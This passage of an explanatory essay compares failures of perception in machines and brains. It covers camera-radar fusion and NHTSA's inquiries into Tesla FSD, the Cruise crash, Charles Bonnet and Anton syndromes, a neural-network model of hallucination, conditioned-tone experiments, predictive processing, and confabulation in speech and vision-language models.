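| Best weights for clear air, used in both | 1.9 m | 17.3 m |
| Best weights for each condition | 1.9 m | 4.9 m |

Musk's argument is correct in clear air if the software takes a plain average of the camera and radar readings, since adding radar then raises the error from 2 metres to 2.7. With suitable weights, radar reduces the error slightly in clear air and greatly in fog. Software that keeps its clear-air weights in fog gets little of that benefit. Fusion therefore still requires channel monitoring, because the software has to detect fog to choose the right weights.

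When one sensor reports a stopped car and the other reports nothing, averaging doesn't help, and the software needs a rule for which to trust. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 foggy stretches of road contain a stopped car. The camera detects half of these cars and never reports one that isn't there. The radar detects 90% of the stopped cars but also reports an obstacle on 1% of the empty stretches.

| The car brakes if | Stopped cars detected, out of 10 | Needless braking |
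| --- | --- | --- |
| The camera reports an obstacle | 5 | 0 |
| Either sensor does | 9.5 | 100 |
| Both sensors do | 4.5 | 0 |

Braking only when both sensors detect an obstacle is worse than using the camera alone. Braking when either sensor detects one catches nearly every stopped car but also causes 100 needless stops, any of which could lead to a rear-end crash. This supports Musk's concern about ordinary radar. The car could ease this trade-off by slowing down and alerting the driver, instead of braking hard, when only the radar detects something. A radar with finer resolution would also produce fewer false detections.

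Musk has accepted this last point, writing to Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but he said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. If so, the remaining dispute is mostly about cost and engineering. Removing radar also didn't resolve the problem of needless braking. NHTSA has asked Tesla about changes since April 2023 to reduce such braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards.

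The agency has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss. The contents are not public, and the document could equally be an argument that Tesla's engineers considered and rejected.

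A second sensor helps more if it fails at different times from the first. If two sensors each miss 1% of obstacles, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If instead both work perfectly except in fog, which is present 2% of the time, and each independently misses half of all obstacles in fog, each still misses 1% overall. But both now miss the same obstacle in 0.5% of cases, 50 times as often. A second camera of the same kind could do even worse, because the two would tend to miss the same obstacles in fog. Radar is valuable here mainly because fog doesn't impair it.

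### An empty road is also a claim about the world

The errors in the earlier cases were mostly inventions, such as a licence plate in a photograph that never arrived. Failing to detect a vehicle ahead is an omission, but it has the same effect as adding a stretch of empty road to the world model. FSD plans a path through the space in front of the car, and that path is safe only if the space is free.

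How strongly the lack of a detection supports an empty road depends on the visibility and on what came before. Let p be the probability of a car ahead before the latest camera frame, and m the chance that the camera misses a car that is there. If the camera never reports a car that isn't there, then after a frame with no detection

P(car | nothing detected) = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

Suppose that m is 1% in clear air and 60% in fog.

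| What the system knew before | Chance of a car before the frame | After no detection in clear air | After no detection in fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No car seen recently | 1% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| A car detected a moment ago | 99% | 50% | 98% |

If a car disappears from the camera's view in fog, it is almost certainly still there, because fog often hides cars and they rarely leave the scene that quickly. Software that drops the car after one empty frame is treating a foggy frame as a clear one, like the banana camera that ignored the fog. The crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead might have involved this error, though NHTSA has not explained why the tracking failed. If the system never detected the vehicle, remembering earlier frames can't help. The chance that a car is there is then low, but it is about 60 times as high as after an empty frame in clear air, which may be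 a good reason to slow down.

Robot maps often label areas as occupied, free or unknown. The "unknown" label lets a planner treat a patch of fog differently from visible tarmac. Without it, the software has to label the fog either occupied or free, and "free" keeps the car moving. If the car's screen then shows an empty lane where the cameras have no usable view, it presents an expectation as an observation, so the omission is also a confabulation. For each crash, NHTSA has requested a recreation of what the screen would have displayed, along with the path that FSD had planned.

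### The Cruise crash

Extra sensors don't guarantee a correct world model. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of these taxis, which braked but also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise told NHTSA in a recall filing that November that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi moved out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

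Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to examine the crash, found that the woman's legs were in view of a side camera after the impact, but the software did not keep track of her. The input contained important evidence, and the system acted on a definite but false account of what had happened. In the Tesla crashes, by contrast, NHTSA's concern is that the cameras provided too little information and the system did not detect this in time.

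The taxi also had no driver to hand control to. Its fallback was to pull over, a choice that depended on the same mistaken classification. A system that gave even a small probability to a person being under the car could have stayed still and called for help. If the collision had really been a side impact, staying still would only have blocked a lane.

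## Brains that lose a sense

People who lose their sight can describe what they see afterwards, and in two neurological conditions they describe things that aren't there. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with failing eyesight see vivid figures that they usually know are not real. In Anton syndrome, people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, and describe scenes to prove it. A brain can therefore produce false content and still recognise it as false, which suggests that generating content and monitoring it are separate functions.

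### Seeing figures and knowing better

In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his grandfather, Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old magistrate who saw men, women, birds and buildings after cataract surgery. Lullin knew that the visions came from his own mind.

*Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) reports that pooled studies found the condition in 10.2% of eye patients and 19.7% of people with significant visual impairment, which would mean about 47 million people worldwide. These figures may be too low, because patients often keep quiet about the condition. In one study, 63% of those interviewed feared that others would think them mentally ill.

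About 72% of the hallucinations are in colour and 63% include movement, and they look sharp even to people whose remaining sight is blurred. Brain imaging has shown activity in face-selective areas while a patient was hallucinating a face, so the hallucinations seem to use the same brain areas as ordinary vision.

Up to 60% of patients don't immediately recognise their hallucinations as unreal, particularly when the image suits its surroundings. A stranger sitting in an armchair is presumably harder to dismiss than one in a fantastic costume. Patients can check by looking straight at the figure, blinking or walking towards it, which can make it vanish. Doctors normally diagnose the syndrome only in people who know the images aren't real, which partly explains why patients "usually know". But the syndrome still shows that people can see vivid false images and judge them soundly at the same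 time.

### Blind without knowing it

Anton syndrome follows damage to the visual areas on both sides of the back of the brain, most often from a stroke. The eyes still work, and the pupils may react to light. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but denied that she had lost her sight and gave confabulated accounts of her surroundings. Other patients blame poor lighting for their failure to see.

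One count found only 28 published cases of Anton syndrome as of 2017. Doctors have reported more since, but *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* also describes it as rare. Some cases probably go unrecognised, because patients who believe they can see don't complain of blindness. The neurologist Macdonald Critchley wrote that relatives or nurses might take days to notice it.

Blindness of this kind doesn't by itself cause the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a 57-year-old man whose strokes on both sides of the visual cortex five years earlier had left him able to perceive only light. He didn't deny his loss then, and developed Anton syndrome only after another stroke. Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021), in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*,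 suggest that the denial requires extra damage to right frontal and parietal areas, which help people monitor their own abilities. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* instead favours damaged connections in the parietal lobe as the explanation, but acknowledges that the cause is unknown. Doctors can't easily decide between these explanations because there are so few cases and strokes rarely damage just one area.

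| Condition | Visual input | False visual content | Patient notices the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortical blindness without denial | Lost | Not necessarily any | Yes |
| Charles Bonnet syndrome | Reduced or lost | Vivid images | Usually |
| Anton syndrome | Lost | Descriptions of scenes | No |

The last two rows differ in the evidence for imagery as well as in monitoring. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome see images they can describe in detail. It is less clear whether people with Anton syndrome experience any image, since anyone who knows they are in a hospital can describe a bed and a door without seeing them. Ben-Levi and colleagues raised the same question about vision-language models, which may answer from an imagined picture or just from the words of the question.

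### A network that starts to hallucinate

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, built an artificial network that reproduces part of the condition. It is a deep Boltzmann machine, with one layer of visible units for the pixels of an image and three layers of hidden units above it. Each unit is either on or off. Connections between neighbouring layers work equally in both directions, so the higher layers also influence the lower ones. A unit switches on with probability

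p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + b)))

where s is the total input from connected units and b, the bias, reflects how easily the unit switches on without any.

The team trained one version on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and another on 60,000 images of squares and triangles. Training adjusts the network until it can generate similar images. The team then recorded each hidden unit's average activity while the network processed its training images.

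To simulate blindness, they fixed the visible layer to a blank image. Activity dropped in every hidden layer. Each unit then repeatedly adjusted its own bias to get back to its usual activity:

new b = old b + r × (usual activity − current activity)

where r is a small constant. Real neurons make similar adjustments over hours to days, a process called homeostatic plasticity. Suppose that a unit is normally on 20% of the time and drops to 5%. With r = 0.1, the first adjustment raises its bias by only 0.015. It would need a total rise of about 1.6 to recover without help from other units, so nothing much happens for a while.

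Then the hidden layers suddenly began to represent digits or shapes again. The researchers saw this by using a second copy of the network to turn the hidden activity back into images. Activity also recovered faster from this point, probably because units that had become easier to switch on were now activating one another. Most patients don't lose their sight suddenly, but in those who do, hallucinations can also begin hours to days later.

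The lost input triggered the hallucinations, but they showed familiar images because the connections between units, which the team left unchanged, still favoured patterns from training. Random flickering could have restored the average activity just as well. People blind from birth would presumably have no familiar images to bring back, even though they know from conversation that bananas are yellow.

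The team varied the damage and the network in several ways:

| Change | Result in the network | Similar observation in patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the top half of the image blanked | Hallucinated shapes stayed in that half and were mostly small | Some people hallucinate only in the damaged part of their visual field |
| Random noise instead of a blank image | Hallucinations began after less adjustment | They may stop once sight is lost completely |
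| First hidden layer silenced after hallucinations began | Hallucinations stopped | Magnetic stimulation of early visual areas interrupted one patient's hallucinations |
| Signals from higher layers strengthened | Hallucinations began after less adjustment | They are more common in drowsy people |
| Training continued on blank or noisy images | The network lost the ability to hallucinate | The syndrome can fade over time |

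When the team blacked out only 65% of the pixels, the network at first classified the images badly, but after its units adjusted, it did almost as well as with intact images. The same adjustment that compensates for partial loss can therefore cause hallucinations when the loss is more severe.

The network also hallucinated when it received a single intact image over and over. Total activity was normal or higher at first, but units that represent other images were too quiet and became easier to switch on. Eventually the network represented shapes that weren't in the picture. A modest increase in the influence of the input brought the real image back. In this model, even clear input can cause hallucinations if it lacks variety. The researchers note that few experiments have tested this in people since the 1960s.

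The model leaves out a great deal, including separate areas for colour and movement, and its images are simple and black-and-white. It also doesn't directly explain why most people with poor sight never hallucinate, though the researchers suggest that people differ in how far their neurons can adjust. They propose that patients can recognise their hallucinations as unreal because only visual areas are affected, so the rest of the brain can still reason about the images. That is plausible, but the network doesn't model this insight because it has no component that judges whether its own state is real.

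Later evidence on overexcitable neurons is mixed. Altieri and Battaglini review a small study that found no consistent difference in the main excitatory and inhibitory brain chemicals between patients and visually impaired people who don't hallucinate, at least when the patients weren't having an episode. Another study used magnetic pulses to make people see flashes of light. The pulse strength required varied more among patients, but may not have differed much on average. Altieri and Battaglini take this as a sign of unstable excitability. However, patients with worse hallucinations needed weaker pulses, which seems to give some support to the simpler idea that their visual cortex is too excitable.

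### Learning to hear a tone that isn't there

Hallucinations can also occur without sensory loss if an expectation is strong enough. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, created such an expectation in the laboratory. Participants saw a checkerboard while listening to noise that might contain a tone. They pressed a button to say whether they had heard one, and held it down longer if they were more confident.

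The experiment had 12 blocks of 30 trials. In the early blocks, the checkerboard usually came with a tone that the person could just detect. In later blocks, the tone was more and more often fainter or missing. The researchers counted a "yes" on a trial with no tone as a conditioned hallucination.

They recruited four groups, which let them separate hearing voices from having a psychotic illness:

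| | Hears voices | Doesn't hear voices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | 15 people | 14 people |
| No diagnosis | 15 people | 15 people |

All four groups reported tones that weren't there. People who heard voices made these false reports more often and more confidently, whether or not they had a diagnosis. The groups differed only when the tone was missing or very faint, so voice-hearers weren't simply pressing "yes" more often on all trials. Brain areas that respond to real tones were also more active during false reports than when people correctly said there was no tone.

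The researchers fitted a model in which a parameter, ν, sets how much weight a person gives to expectation relative to the sound. At ν = 1 the two count equally. In a simplified example, the checkerboard leads someone to expect a tone with 80% probability, while the sound alone suggests 10%. The weighted average is 45% if ν is 1 and about 63% if ν is 3. Voice-hearers had higher values of ν on average. People with psychosis, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to learn that the link between checkerboard and tone was weakening.

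Powers and colleagues also measured how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, and found no significant difference between the groups. The experiment is therefore evidence about how false perceptions arise, and gives little reason to think that voice-hearers monitor their perceptions less well. But with about 15 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

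*Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports that several later studies have found the same link with everyday hallucinations, including one that used a visual version of the task. But the effect depends on the method. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which nobody saw the expected colour after hearing a tone, and a later one in which up to 95% of participants had at least one conditioned hallucination. Studies that made people judge the second stimulus during training had stronger results than those that let them watch passively.

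### Predictive processing and its critics

Predictive processing is a family of theories that explains both the trained tone and Charles Bonnet syndrome. According to these theories, higher levels of the brain continually predict the activity of lower levels, which send back the difference between prediction and input. The brain then corrects its estimate by an amount that depends on how reliable it takes the input to be:

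estimate = prediction + w × (input − prediction)

w = input precision / (input precision + prediction precision)

Precision is 1/error², so this is the same rule that gave the best weights for a car's camera and radar. Suppose the brain predicts a brightness of 10 and the input from the eyes is 2. If they are equally precise, the estimate is 6. If the input is only a ninth as precise as the prediction, w is 0.1 and the estimate is 9.2.

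Giving less weight to a damaged eye is sensible, but that alone doesn't explain why someone would see a detailed stranger in an empty room. If the brain averaged over everything that might be there, the result would be vague, like the blurred average that some image-reconstruction software returns. To produce a particular figure, the brain would have to pick one possibility and present it as the scene. The deep Boltzmann machine does something like this, because it draws samples instead of averaging. But most samples should look typical, whereas many patients see people in elaborate costumes or fantastic creatures. Reichert and colleagues suggest that the network's malformed digits may correspond to these odder images, but the comparison is loose.

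The theory also allows two causes that are hard to tell apart, which *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes as overconfident expectations and too little weight on the senses. Suppose someone expects a tone half the time, and what they hear is nine times as likely without a tone as with one. Their estimated chance of a tone is then 10%. It rises to 50% if they come to expect a tone 90% of the time, or if their expectation stays the same but their hearing becomes so poor that noise sounds identical with and without a tone.

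Restoring sight, for example by cataract surgery, can end the hallucinations of Charles Bonnet syndrome, but better input may do little for someone who hallucinates mainly because of a strong expectation. Fry and colleagues consider whether a person's confidence could distinguish weak input from strong expectation, since weak evidence should leave people unsure. The confidence of the voice-hearers in the tone experiment would then suggest strong expectations. However, weak evidence could also produce high confidence if the brain mistakes its own prediction for new input and counts it repeatedly.

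Critics have objected to this flexibility. Some researchers have blamed the voices heard in psychosis on expectations that are too weak, and others on ones that are too strong. A theory with many levels can accommodate both explanations by applying them to different levels. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis described Bayesian explanations in their field as "just-so stories". Altieri and Battaglini, who favour predictive processing, acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested it directly in people with Charles Bonnet syndrome.

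Another objection is that expectation may change what people report without changing what they experience. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, people chose between two answers and reproduced what they had seen. An illusion of line length affected both. Rewarding one answer, or making it correct more often, shifted the choices but not the reproductions. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* argues that merely asking people to detect something adds bias to their reports, and the tone experiment is a detection task. These studies used visual judgements rather than trained tones, and *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* acknowledges that reproduction can be biased too. The brain imaging is evidence that people did hear the missing tone, but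 it isn't decisive, because imagining a sound can also activate auditory areas.

Research on hearing speech in noise has the same ambiguity. *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) combined 15 studies with 1,391 participants. People with hallucinations, or a tendency towards them, were about half a standard deviation more willing to report a voice. Those without a diagnosis were also slightly worse at distinguishing a voice from noise, but the evidence for patients was unclear. The greater willingness could come from expecting a voice or from requiring less evidence before answering yes. It may also have little to do with recent training. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* cites studies in which hallucination-prone people seemed to have a general expectation of hearing speech,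 rather than a stronger response to expectations the experimenter had created.

### How far the comparison with machines goes

Brains and artificial systems both fill gaps with what they have learned. The deep Boltzmann machine given a blank image produces digits, and Whisper given silence produces the closing lines of videos. Whisper's first invented word makes the rest of a stock phrase more likely, much as the checkerboard in the tone experiment makes a tone seem more likely.

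Chatbot confabulation differs in timing from Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which images can take days to appear and come without anyone asking a question. A chatbot can describe a missing photograph on the first request, and further missing photographs don't make it more likely to do so. Its connections and biases normally stay fixed while people use it, so nothing in it becomes more excitable when images stop arriving. Reichert and colleagues' artificial network therefore explains a process that most current AI systems don't have.

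Anton syndrome, in which blind people behave as if they can see, looks similar to a vision-language model describing a photograph nobody sent. Whisper, a speech recognition model, often transcribes words from silence even though its internal activity separates silence from speech almost perfectly. Similarly, one proposed explanation of Anton syndrome is that patients' brains contain signs of the vision loss that don't reach the areas responsible for awareness or speech.

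But strokes cause the patients' condition, and they may have destroyed both the input and the ability to notice its absence, so what patients say may reflect both losses. A vision-language model that receives no image is still intact, and more training can teach it to check for one, as Ahmed and colleagues showed with black images, but a patient whose monitoring areas are damaged can't necessarily learn to check in the same way.

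People with Charles Bonnet syndrome can also check whether the figure is real by reaching for it, walking towards it or asking someone else in the room. Gemini 3 could make a similar check once Karpathy turned on its search tool, and it then accepted that the year was 2025. A chatbot with no such tool has to judge a doubtful input using only the conversation and what it learned in training.
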